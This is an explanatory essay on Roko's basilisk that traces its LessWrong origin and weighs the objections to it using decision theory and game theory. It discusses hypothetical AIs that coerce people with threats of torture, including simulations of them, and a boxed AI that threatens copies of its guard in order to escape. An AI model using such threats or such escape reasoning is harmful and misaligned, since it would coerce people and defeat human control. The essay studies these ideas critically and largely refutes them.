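# Objections to Roko's Basilisk and how well they hold up

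## What does Roko's Basilisk claim, and what must be true for it to work?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligent AI that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help to create it. The argument is that people who foresee the punishment will help in order to escape it, which makes the AI arrive sooner. A user called Roko posted the idea on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. In legend a basilisk kills with a glance, and in David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT" it is an image that kills anyone who sees it. The name stuck because Roko's AI would punish only people who already knew it might exist. Nearly everyone who has examined the argument rejects it, though they disagree about where it goes wrong.

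The basilisk is a hypothetical future AI that would punish non-helpers, meaning people who knew such an AI was possible and did not work or pay to bring it about. The argument claims that this AI would have reason to punish them, and that people alive now therefore have reason to help.

### What Roko wrote

Roko was writing for readers who followed the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, worked there on what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence that reliably preserves what people value. In 2004 he had proposed that such an AI pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would want if they knew more and thought better, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. For example, if a thirsty man asked for the bottle on the shelf, unaware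 that it held bleach, a machine following his extrapolated volition would bring him water instead.

Roko worried that an AI with this admirable goal might do something dreadful. The critical wiki RationalWiki quotes the central passage of his post in its article *Roko's basilisk*. If a superintelligence arrives and things go well, Roko wrote, it may have precommitted to punish every potential donor who knew about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. People who had ignored these risks would enjoy a world of plenty, but perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help would not.

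More than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence could presumably save many of them, so more people die each day it is delayed. If the prospect of punishment brings in donations, and the donations bring the AI forward even slightly, then the suffering of a few donors leads to a much larger good. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism adds up benefits and harms across everyone and favors the largest total. He also thought the AI would be more inclined to punish people who had considered the threat and still given too little. This makes some sense, since a threat can't influence anyone who has never thought of it.

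The AI could punish a simulation of the person instead of the original, who might be long dead. This simulation would be a computer-run copy that thinks and feels as the person did, and the AI could use it first to predict what the person would do and then to inflict the punishment. Roko also offered donors a way to escape. On the "many worlds" reading of quantum mechanics, anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of reality, so a donor could buy one, firmly resolve to give away any winnings, and count the bargain as kept. Later discussions mostly omit this proposal, and the threat does not depend on it.

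Roko's post was an argument against building this kind of AI. When another member objected that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm the institute rather than bring it money, he replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute's researchers to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to punish the people trying to reduce existential risk.

Roko held that if people build a CEV-driven AI, it will punish those who didn't help, and he took this as a reason not to build it. Many retellings turn his argument into one for building such an AI. The LessWrong contributor Rob Bensinger corrected this in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), with examples from Business Insider and other outlets whose moral was that people had better help the machines. He explained that the confusion is between asserting "if P, then Q" and asserting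 P. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) keeps the AI benevolent but has it coerce people into building it. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, the AI is no longer benevolent: people can help an all-powerful AI and become obsolete, or refuse and risk eternal punishment. Bensinger also observed that the sites which describe the basilisk as a fundraising device never cite anyone who used it that way.

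A proof that people should ignore such threats would refute the popular version, which concludes that people should help create the AI, but it would not by itself answer Roko's question of whether a well-meaning AI with the wrong design would punish people anyway.

### The deletion and the ban

Within four hours Yudkowsky had rebuked Roko in capital letters, deleted the post and its comments, and banned further discussion. The ban lasted about five years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right about CEV. He feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work, saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it, and was angry that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would publish it. Distress over the scenario was also a factor. Roko had mentioned someone at the institute who had nightmares about it, and Yudkowsky's deletion notice referred to psychological harm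 to some readers.

Outsiders took the ban as a sign that LessWrong believed in the basilisk, and members could not easily correct them on a forum where the subject was off limits. The anthropologist Beth Singler does describe uproar and anxiety on the forum in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), and according to RationalWiki's article, some commenters complained that merely reading the post had put them in greater danger. But Bensinger reports that other commenters promptly rejected Roko's main points, both as a reason to support AI safety work and as a reason to oppose it. Even *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later post whose author thinks the threat deserves to be taken seriously, opens by acknowledging an apparent consensus on LessWrong that the basilisk does not work.

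In a 2016 survey, six years after Roko's post, 1,469 volunteers who read LessWrong and related blogs gave an opinion on whether his argument was correct. Of these, 1,055 said no, 339 said yes but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 75 said yes outright. Eight of the 75 had also said they did not know what the argument was. About half of respondents had worried about it at some point, if only for seconds, and nearly nine in ten of those never worried for more than an hour at a time.

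### The ideas it borrows

A puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 helps explain why anyone found the argument interesting. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. Before you choose, the being has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that one, or left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

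Under causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory among academics, an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off whatever it contains. But people who reason this way end up with less money. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, those who take only the opaque box receive $990,000 on average, and those who take both receive $11,000.

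Logical decision theories recommend taking one box. Under these theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The being in Newcomb's problem has in effect already worked through your reasoning, so when you settle on one box, you also settle what it predicted. Yudkowsky proposed the first of these theories, timeless decision theory (TDT). In updateless decision theory (UDT), from the cryptographer Wei Dai, the agent chooses a policy covering every situation instead of choosing one act at a time. Functional decision theory (FDT) came later. This work was unfinished in 2010. Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on TDT put off the formal algorithm, as RationalWiki points out.

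This kind of influence is acausal because it works through prediction or similarity, without any signal passing between the agents. For example, suppose two copies of one program are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. A program that follows CDT defects because defecting earns more whatever the other copy does ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing). Its copy does the same, so each gets $1. A program that follows a logical decision theory takes into account that both copies will make the same choice, so it cooperates and gets $10.

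The last idea is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one would otherwise have no reason to carry out later. For example, a landlord threatens to sue a tenant over an unpaid $50, although the suit would cost him $500. Once the tenant has refused to pay, the landlord has no reason to sue. If he had first signed a contract under which he forfeits $1,000 unless he sues, he would have a reason, and a tenant who knew about the contract would take the threat seriously.

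Roko combined these ideas. A person in 2010 might predict what a future AI will do, even though the AI cannot send anything back to 2010 or show anyone a signed contract before it exists. If that prediction reliably tracks the AI's real policy, a policy of punishing non-helpers could influence the person acausally, much as each copy's choice bears on the other's. An AI that followed CDT would regard past donations as settled. That is why the argument appeared on a forum whose founder had proposed an alternative to CDT, and why Roko could present it as a problem for two of Yudkowsky's ideas at once.

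### The premises

In its popular form, the one that ends in a reason to help, the argument needs six premises.

1. An AI of the relevant kind will exist, or has a large enough chance of existing to matter.
2. It will be able to identify non-helpers, or to simulate them if they are dead.
3. The punishment matters to them, even if it falls on a simulation.
4. The expectation of punishment makes people help, so that the AI becomes likelier or arrives sooner.
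5. The AI therefore has reason to punish.
6. No other consideration outweighs the threat.

Doubts about whether such an AI will ever exist (premise 1) weaken the argument but do not refute it, because a severe enough punishment can seem like a reason to act even if its probability is modest. Some months after the deletion, Roko wrote of probabilities of around 1 in 500. Doubts about several premises weaken the argument more, because all six must be true. If each independently had an even chance, the chance of all six being true would be 1 in 64.

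Premise 2, that the AI can find or reconstruct people, faces a physical difficulty. A faithful copy of someone long dead would require an enormous amount of information about that person's brain and life, and RationalWiki's article points out that most of it will no longer exist. This is a good objection to the scenario in which an AI resurrects people from past centuries. It has less force for a non-helper who is still alive when the AI arrives, because the AI could punish that person directly. It also doesn't settle whether a rough copy would be enough.

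Premise 3, that a simulation's suffering matters to the original person, depends on a view of personal identity. Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong held that a mind is a pattern of information, so an exact copy of you is you, and you should care about its future as you do about your own. Someone who regards the copy as a separate being has no reason to fear its punishment for their own sake. RationalWiki calls the whole threat meaningless without the LessWrong view. That is a little too strong, because a person may care about a copy as they would about a stranger or a twin, and the AI would not need a copy to punish someone still alive when it is built.

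Premise 4, that expecting punishment makes people help, faces several objections. People may work against the AI instead, as the member with the pitchforks predicted. They may also adopt a policy of never giving in, so that threatening them would achieve nothing. Yudkowsky has also argued that nobody today knows enough about a future AI for its actual decisions to depend on what they predict.

The best-known objections are to premise 5, that the AI would have a reason to punish. The AI may benefit from being expected to punish, but actually punishing people uses up resources and comes too late to influence any donations. This is time inconsistency, in which an agent gains from being expected to do something that it will have no reason to do when the time comes. The landlord has the same problem before he signs his contract. Critics who say that a benevolent AI would not torture people are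 also objecting to this premise, since cruelty would count against the AI's own goals whatever it gained.

Finally, other considerations may outweigh the threat (premise 6). The most familiar is that other possible AIs could make opposite demands. People have long raised the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because of what is at stake.

### Three versions

People who discuss the basilisk often have different machines in mind, and a good reply to one can miss another.

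The AI in Roko's original version is benevolent and pursues coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It punishes people reluctantly, because arriving earlier would let it save more lives. Its benevolence is its motive for punishing them, but also the most obvious reason to doubt that it would.

A later version of the argument does not need the AI to be benevolent. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* concedes that Roko's own AI is unlikely to exist and replaces it with one whose goals depend on its existence. Those goals could be almost anything. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, gets more paperclips if it exists, so it too would gain from people who help to create it. Objections that appeal to the AI's kindness therefore do not apply to this version. The change also removes the good end that was meant to justify the punishment, which leaves fear as the only reason to help.

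The third version starts from the possibility that the reader is already a simulation. Stuart Armstrong raised this idea on LessWrong in February 2010, in a post about an AI confined to a computer. The AI tells its guard that it will run many copies of him, each convinced that he is the real guard, and will torture every copy that refuses to release it. The guard then has to consider that he may be one of the copies. Roko did not use this argument, although later accounts often combine it with his. The simulations in Roko's argument served to predict people and to suffer in their place, while the original people lived safely in the past. In the version that borrows from Armstrong, the AI exists when the choice is made and the person choosing may be inside its computer, so the AI no longer has to influence a choice made before it existed.

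## What would an AI gain by punishing people after it already exists?

Once the basilisk exists, punishing people who didn't help create it can't make it arrive any earlier. According to the LessWrong wiki, commenters raised this objection to Roko's post at the time.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller version on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that the most blatant obstacle is that a future agent has no incentive to follow through on the threat, because "it just expends resources at no gain to itself". He added that this follows under causal decision theory (CDT) because the future cannot cause the past.

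### A game with two moves

The reasoning is easier to check in a small game. A person moves first and can either help to create the AI, losing 10 points, or do nothing. If she helps, the AI arrives early and gets 100 points. If she does nothing, it still arrives, but later, and gets 60. It can then leave her alone or punish her. If it punishes her, she loses 1,000 points and the AI loses 1, which leaves it with 59.

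| What happens | Person gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −10 | 100 |
| She does nothing and the AI leaves her alone | 0 | 60 |
| She does nothing and the AI punishes her | −1,000 | 59 |

This setup favors the basilisk argument because it assumes the AI will exist whatever she does. If the AI could not exist without her help, her refusal would leave no AI to punish her.

Game theorists solve games like this by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then the one before it. The AI moves last. It gets 60 if it leaves the person alone and 59 if it punishes her, so it leaves her alone. She can foresee this, so she is choosing between −10 for helping and 0 for doing nothing, and she does nothing. Raising the punishment from 1,000 to a million would not change the answer, because her suffering affects only her own payoff and the AI would still be comparing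 60 with 59.

Another pair of plans also looks stable. Suppose the person helps, and the AI plans to punish her if she doesn't. She loses 10 by helping but would lose 1,000 by refusing, so she has no reason to switch. The AI has no reason to switch either, because it gets its 100 and never has to carry out the punishment. This pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing their own plan while the other keeps theirs. That partly explains why the basilisk argument can seem to hold together.

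This equilibrium relies on a plan to punish that the AI never has to carry out. The textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* explains that a Nash equilibrium can depend on promises that nobody would keep if the occasion arose. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's plan must be the best one from every point in the game onward, including points that the game never reaches if everyone follows their plans. Once the person has refused, the subgame, or the part of the game still to be played, is just the AI's choice between 60 for leaving her alone and 59 for punishing her, so a plan to punish her fails the test. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is the one that backward induction found, in which she does nothing and the AI leaves her alone.

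The person does not need to be certain of punishment to give in. With these numbers, she would help if she thought its probability was above 1 in 100, because a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. A worse punishment would lower the threshold, so she would get little comfort from hearing that the AI probably wouldn't punish her. The objection is stronger than that, because if it is right, an AI with these payoffs has no reason to punish at all. An AI might still punish for no reason, but the basilisk argument is about an AI that has a reason, and one without a reason might just as well hurt the people who helped.

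The AI gains the difference between 100 and 60 if people believe the threat, whether or not it carries the threat out. One reply in a LessWrong thread, *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal...*, argues that a superintelligence does best by tricking you into expecting torture and then not using any resources on it. Yudkowsky made the same point on Reddit.

It also wouldn't help such an AI if people could see exactly how it thinks. In the LessWrong wiki's example, Alice lives earlier than an agent called Bob but can read his program. If Bob follows CDT, Alice can see that he won't waste resources punishing a one-off decision she has already made, so he cannot blackmail her.

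### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Economists had studied this kind of threat for decades before Roko's post. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling distinguished it from a simpler kind, such as a country's threat to fight if attacked, which only announces what the country would want to do anyway. Someone who threatens to ram a car that won't give way, or to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour, has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the event or after. Any results the threat may get come from making it. If it fails, Schelling wrote, "its deterrence value is zero", and only a commitment made earlier could still move anyone to act on it. In *The Art of Commitment*, he remarked that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the moment came.

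A threat is credible if the threatener would still have reason to carry it out after being defied. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies this test to a threat made by humans against a selfish AI. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it. If it steals, the humans can put up with the harm or impose a sanction. Their threat to sanction is credible only if, after a theft, they would lose less by imposing the sanction than by putting up with the harm. When the threat is credible, the AI does better to buy. The basilisk, by contrast, lost 40 when the person failed to help, and punishing her recovers none of it.

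Schelling listed several ways to make a threat believable when the threatener would rather not carry it out. The threatener can stake a reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, as the landlord did before he threatened to sue, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying it out. All of these require the threatener to act before the other side chooses, and to let the other side know. An AI that doesn't yet exist can do neither. Schelling also observed that the best defense against a threat is to carry out the forbidden act before anyone makes the threat, because afterwards there is "neither incentive nor commitment for retaliation". The non-helper is in this position because she had already failed to help before there was an AI to threaten her.

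Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same difficulty in economic policy. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. It says it will not pay for levees there, and if people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But people know that once houses are standing, the government will want to protect them. So they build on the flood plain, and army engineers then build the dams and levees. Patents raise a similar problem. Before an invention exists, the promise of a patent encourages people to work on it. Once it exists, everyone else would be better off if the government broke the promise and let anyone copy it.

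These are cases of time inconsistency, like the landlord's threat to sue before he had signed his contract. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, people make a choice in period 1 based partly on the policy they expect in period 2. A government that waits until period 2 takes that choice as fixed and picks the best policy from there. A government that plans both periods at the outset also counts the effect of the later policy on the earlier choice, multiplied by the value of that effect. The two methods agree only if this extra term is zero. In the game with the AI, the term is worth 40 at the outset, because the expectation of punishment raises the AI's payoff from 60 to 100. By the time the AI can act, the person has already chosen, so the AI only compares a payoff of 60 with one of 59.

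The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize identified the time consistency problem as the key insight of their paper. The two economists said that shortsightedness does not cause it, since their policymaker may weigh the entire future correctly. The problem arises because nothing makes a later policymaker count the effect of a decision on expectations that people formed earlier. So it doesn't help to suppose that the basilisk is vastly more intelligent than a government, because greater intelligence would only make it clearer to the AI that the donations are in the past.

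Governments can get around the problem by binding themselves, for example with a law against building on the flood plain. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a guide to the paper for general readers, explains that rules make announcements credible. But someone has to adopt the rule before people start to build.

### Why people and states punish anyway

People and governments often punish past acts, usually for reasons they could defend. Courts send car thieves to prison, for example, even though the sentence doesn't return the car. If the objection is that there is never any point in punishing what can't be undone, it proves too much, because it would make all such punishment irrational.

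One reason to punish people is to deter future offences. Fining a driver for speeding can't undo the offence, but it can discourage other drivers, and perhaps the same one, from speeding later. The basilisk comes into existence only once. After that, nobody is still deciding whether to help create it, so the punishment would deter nobody.

Reputation is a closely related reason, and it has given game theorists more trouble. The standard example comes from *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), a working paper published in its final form in 1978. A chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival store. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0. Intuitively, the chain should fight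 a few early price wars to deter later competitors.

Backward induction gives the opposite answer. In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town cannot deter the last competitor, and the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every competitor enters and the chain collects 40 in total. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that "always fight, never enter" is another Nash equilibrium of this game. It has the same flaw as "help or face punishment", since the chain never has to fight as long as nobody enters.

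Selten did not expect well-informed people to play this way. Suppose the chain resolves to fight in the first 17 towns, and this scares off every competitor there. It then earns 5 in each of those towns and 2 in each of the last three, for a total of 91. Even if ten of those competitors enter anyway and it fights them all, it still earns 41. Selten concluded that a theory of human strategy must allow for limited rationality. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that early price wars can also make sense for a fully rational chain if its competitors are unsure about its motives. If they think there is even a small chance that the owner enjoys price wars, each one he fights makes that seem more likely, and later competitors stay away.

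Backward induction is therefore not a reliable guide to every long series of threats, and the chain store is a likely counterexample to using it against the basilisk. But the chain's reputation is valuable only while there are more towns to come, and even the owner who fights 17 times shares the market at the end. The basilisk is like a chain with only one town, so it has no later rivals to deter. Schelling wrote more generally in 1960 that people can pledge their reputation behind a threat only if there is "continuity between the present and subsequent issues".

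States also imprison people to stop them from doing further harm. This reason doesn't apply to the non-helper, whose offense was failing to help create the AI, because she can't repeat it now that the AI exists. If she endangered the AI in some other way, it would have reason to stop her, but it would have the same reason to stop a dangerous person who had helped create it, and it wouldn't need to torture either of them. Nor does the reason apply to a simulation of someone long dead, which is no danger to anyone.

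A judge may think a sentence is pointless in a particular case but impose it because the law requires it, while the state benefits from having laws that people can count on. No law requires a future AI to punish people who didn't help create it. Whether its own design or decision theory could bind it in the same way is a question about precommitment and logical decision theories.

People also punish out of anger. They will pay to hurt someone who has wronged them, even a stranger they will never meet again. The basilisk is usually imagined as a calculating machine, but some machines might not be, so this motive needs to be examined along with the better arguments for the others.

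### Other AIs, later opponents and revenge

The basilisk might care about its reputation with other AIs, even if there are no non-helpers left to influence. A user called TomR suggested something like this in 2019 on the discussion page of the LessWrong wiki article. He accepted that the usual refutation ("why would it bother?") makes sense, unless the AI is trying to establish credibility.

This is possible, but punishing non-helpers would be an odd way to do it. It would show other AIs that this one hurts powerless people for ignoring a demand it never made to them. An AI negotiating with it would presumably want to know whether it keeps agreements and carries out threats it has actually made, and it could show this in its dealings with them. Some of the audience might also disapprove. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which defends the argument, considers that an AI friendly to living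 things might retaliate. The post concedes that if the basilisk expected to lose even a millionth of its territory this way, punishing people would have to gain it at least as much. The author thinks that it very plausibly could, and that a millionth is probably a vast overestimate of the risk. Even then, someone would have to show that some audience rewards this particular cruelty, and the basilisk argument gives no reason to think so.

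TomR also suggested that the AI would punish people who go on opposing it. His example was self-driving cars. About 1.25 million people die on the roads each year, so a self-driving system that halved that number would save more than 600,000 lives a year. Some people would still oppose it because it would also kill a few who would otherwise have lived. He asked why a utilitarian AI would not kill 100,000 dissenters a year for a net saving of around 500,000 lives.

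This unpleasant possibility is a good reason to be careful about what goals people give to powerful machines, but it is ordinary coercion. The AI in this example already exists, its opponents are still acting, and removing them changes what happens next. Whether they helped to create it is irrelevant. It would target someone who gave the project all her savings and now campaigns against the cars, but not someone who never gave a penny and doesn't mind the cars. A person who worries about such an AI has reason to want it built differently or not at all, and no reason to fund it.

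The AI might punish past non-helpers to intimidate its present opponents, but it would get more obedience by overlooking people's past failure to help. A threat deters people to the extent that they expect worse treatment if they resist than if they comply. Suppose the AI punishes 90 percent of the people who oppose it now, and also 90 percent of those who failed to help in the past, however well they behave today. A past non-helper then faces the same risk whether she resists or submits, so the threat gives her no reason to submit.

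In the LessWrong discussion *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, one commenter states the usual objection that no rational agent follows through on a threat unless doing so causes some benefit. Others suggest that the AI might itself fear punishment by something more powerful if it fails to punish us. That would give it a reason, but the more powerful enforcer would need one too, perhaps fear of a still more powerful enforcer. One commenter imagines a very long chain of this kind that ends with the heat death of the universe, which would make the fear unfounded. As with the chain store, the last enforcer has nobody to fear and gains nothing by punishing, so it doesn't, and the one before it has nothing to fear either. If the chain had no last member, backward induction would have nowhere to start, as Kydland and Prescott noted of problems with infinitely many periods. That would block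 this refutation, but it wouldn't be evidence that the enforcers exist.

The remaining motive is revenge. Suppose the AI gets enjoyment worth 2 from punishing non-helpers. Punishing then brings it 61 instead of 59, which is more than the 60 it gets by leaving people alone. The threat is credible, and "help or face punishment" is subgame perfect, so Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to an AI like this. Schelling mentioned that threateners can pretend to want revenge badly enough to punish even when it leaves them worse off, though he thought this option was "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful".

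If the AI punishes people because it wants revenge, that desire needs an explanation. An AI that wants to save lives or make paperclips doesn't start wanting revenge just because the threat of revenge would have been useful before it existed. Its builders might give it the desire deliberately, but then the danger comes from their choice to build a vengeful machine, and the obvious remedy is not to build one. The desire might also arise by accident, but then there is no reason to expect it to be directed at people who didn't help create the AI. It could just as easily be directed at those who did. The original argument was interesting because it seemed to show that an AI with good or ordinary goals would be driven to punish people. The idea that an AI might simply like punishing people is much less surprising, and the reasons it would be bad don't depend on decision theory.

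### A small cost and no gain

Critics often combine the claim that punishment would use a lot of resources with the claim that it would achieve nothing. Yudkowsky's sentence contains both claims, but one is stronger than the other.

The claim that punishment would take too many resources is weak. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence would need to simulate one suffering person, and it might be a trivial part of its resources. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* correctly replies that the resources used matter only in comparison with what the AI gains by using them. It also says the AI could use fewer by punishing people only in a few randomly selected universes. In the game, a 2 percent chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 20, which is worse than losing 10 by helping. So a plan to punish 2 percent of non-helpers, if people believed in it, would be enough to make them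 help. The plan would be well worth making in advance, because the AI would lose an average of 0.02 for each person who refused and gain 40 from each person who gave in.

The plan still fails because the AI can't make it in advance. By the time the AI can act, the person has already refused, and a 2 percent chance of punishing her leaves it with 59.98 on average, less than the 60 it would have if it never punished her. Not punishing would still be better if the loss from punishment were a millionth as large, because punishment gains the AI nothing. The result changes only if the AI loses nothing at all by punishing. It would then be indifferent between punishing and not punishing, and "help or face punishment" would technically be subgame perfect, but the AI would still have no reason to punish anyone. It is also hard to see how the AI could lose nothing, since the computer running the simulation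 could be doing something else the AI wants.

So the objection depends on the claim that punishment brings no gain, which a defender of the basilisk has to deny. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* does so by arguing that the AI gains by existing in a larger share of possible worlds, because people in those worlds followed the same reasoning and helped. In the game, this gain is the difference of 40 between early and late arrival. An AI that follows CDT cannot count that difference as a gain from punishing. Yudkowsky warned in the same 2014 thread that CDT has serious critics, including himself, and that most arguments against its advice to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma are implicitly arguments against this objection too.

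## Could a commitment or a different decision theory give it a reason to punish?

Causal decision theory (CDT) advises defecting against an exact copy of yourself in the prisoner's dilemma. People who reject this advice say that the two choices are not independent, so neither player should treat the other's as fixed. As Yudkowsky saw, a defender of the basilisk can reply in the same way. People's predictions of the AI's policy, and so their decisions about whether to help, may depend on what that policy really is.

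A defender can also accept CDT and suppose that, before people chose, something committed the AI to punishing them. This is the simpler idea, and Roko wrote of an AI that had precommitted.

### Who could bind the AI, and when?

Suppose that in the two-move game a device will punish the person automatically if she refuses to help. She now loses 10 if she helps and 1,000 if she refuses, so she helps. The AI gets 100 instead of 60 and loses nothing on punishment, because none takes place. The device is worth 40 to the AI, but only if it is in place and the person knows about it before she chooses.

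The AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't install the device in time. Once it is running, it could bind itself to punish anyone who refuses its later demands, as a government might. But binding itself to punish people who had already refused would leave it with 59 instead of 60, the same as punishing them without the device.

A weaker AI that was already running could bind a more powerful successor to punish people who didn't help build it, while those people were still deciding whether to help. The commitment would influence them only if the weaker AI told them about it. They would then face an ordinary threat from an existing machine, and they could report the threat to the police or switch the machine off.

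The AI's builders are better placed than the AI to commit it to punishing people, since they exist before it does and decide how it works. They could program it to punish non-helpers and announce this to raise money, but they seem to have little reason to. Most people who want a powerful AI want it to do things like cure diseases or make them rich, and punishing people does neither. Using the threat to raise money would be extortion by identifiable people, and everyone they threatened would have a reason to stop the project. They could avoid this by keeping the plan secret, but then they couldn't use it to raise money.

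The builders would face the same problem of time inconsistency as the AI. If the announcement works and the donations come in, the builders can still delete the punishment routine before launch. Deleting it saves the AI some resources and removes the risk that a mistake will turn the routine on the builders. Donors can foresee this, so they have little reason to believe the announcement unless something binds the builders too. A contract or a program that nobody can alter might bind them. Such a project is possible in principle, but people would know about it and its danger from its threats, without needing the basilisk argument.

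The builders might also act out of fear, each working on a punishing AI because she expects the others to finish it and doesn't want to be punished. But this requires all of them to settle on the same punishing AI when almost any other AI, or none, would suit them better. If they don't expect each other to build it, none of them has a reason to start.

### Intending to do something pointless

People often do things simply because they have decided to, without any contract or device binding them to it. Perhaps an AI could resolve to punish non-helpers in the same way.

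In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which this is surprisingly difficult. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you may change your mind once it is in your account.

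If you plan to change your mind in the morning, you don't really intend to drink the toxin. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. The contract forbids getting around this by hypnosis or by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka concluded that you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He thought that intentions depend on reasons for acting, and the money gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. In the same way, you can't believe something just because someone offers to pay you for believing it.

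The basilisk's donations correspond to the million dollars, and punishing people corresponds to drinking the toxin. If Kavka is right, even an AI that could have made up its mind in 2010 would have found it hard to intend to punish anyone, because it could foresee that it would have no reason to do so. The actual basilisk is in a worse position than you are at midnight, because it did not exist in 2010 and so could not have intended anything then.

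Kavka had already found this gap between intending and acting in nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka argued that it is right for the nation to form the intention, since this will very probably prevent the attack, but wrong to carry it out. He also argued that a rational and morally good agent can't form it. An agent disposed to retaliate either doesn't treat the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive for itself, and so isn't moral, or does treat them that way, and so isn't rational.

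Kavka's argument creates a difficulty for Roko's AI, which is supposed to adopt a cruel plan for good reasons. If he is right, the AI would have to become less good or less rational before it could sincerely intend to punish anyone.

### Carrying out a threat that it was rational to make

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, it is also rational to retaliate when the policy fails to deter. This argument would help a defender of the basilisk because, if it is correct, the usefulness of the threat would justify the punishment.

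David Lewis rejected this step in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He agreed that it can be rational to form the intention, but he pointed out that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so one can be right even if the other is wrong. Lewis added that to give yourself such an intention, you would have to implant a desire that would move you to carry it out. Acting on it would then be rational only in the minimal sense of satisfying one desire that clashes with the rest. Builders who gave an otherwise ordinary AI a desire to punish would be doing much the same thing, and the result would simply be a vengeful machine.

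By the time he wrote *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier had changed his mind about most threats, but he still defended keeping promises that have stopped being useful. In one of his examples, a farmer asks a neighbor to help with his harvest and assures her that he will help with hers a week later. He is about to retire to Florida, so once she has helped him he has nothing to gain by helping her. Gauthier thinks the farmer should help anyway, because he will still be better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone. Gauthier would drink the toxin for the same reason, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

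A failed threat is different. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer and his neighbor share the upkeep of a lane, and he threatens to let it decay if she stops contributing. If she stops anyway, he would do better to maintain it alone than to carry out his threat, and he would also have done better never to have threatened her. The basilisk is in the same position when someone refuses to help. Punishing that person leaves it with 59, but it would have had 60 if it had never planned to punish.

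Gauthier did allow for threats that belong to a larger policy. A firm might retaliate whenever a competitor cuts its prices, even when retaliation is a mistake in the particular case. He thought this could be rational as long as the firm was still better off than if it had never adopted the policy. That condition rules out what he called apocalyptic threats, which would ruin the threatener if they failed, but it doesn't rule out threats like the basilisk's, which would take little to carry out. Suppose each of 1,000 people could bring the AI a gain of 40 by helping, and none of them would help without the threat. If 100 gave in, the AI would gain 4,000 and lose 900 by punishing the rest, at 1 each. An AI that had adopted this policy in advance could then follow through under Gauthier's revised view. But the basilisk hadn't adopted any policy when people refused, because it didn't exist.

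In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Derek Parfit thought that even Gauthier's revised view allowed too much. He imagined two people on a desert island who can see each other's real dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to make the other his slave. She escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, since he can see that threatening her is now pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Becoming a threat-ignorer was rational, but if she ignores this threat, they will both die. Parfit argued that ignoring it would be irrational, even if her disposition had saved her life in the past, and that she should now try to lose that disposition.

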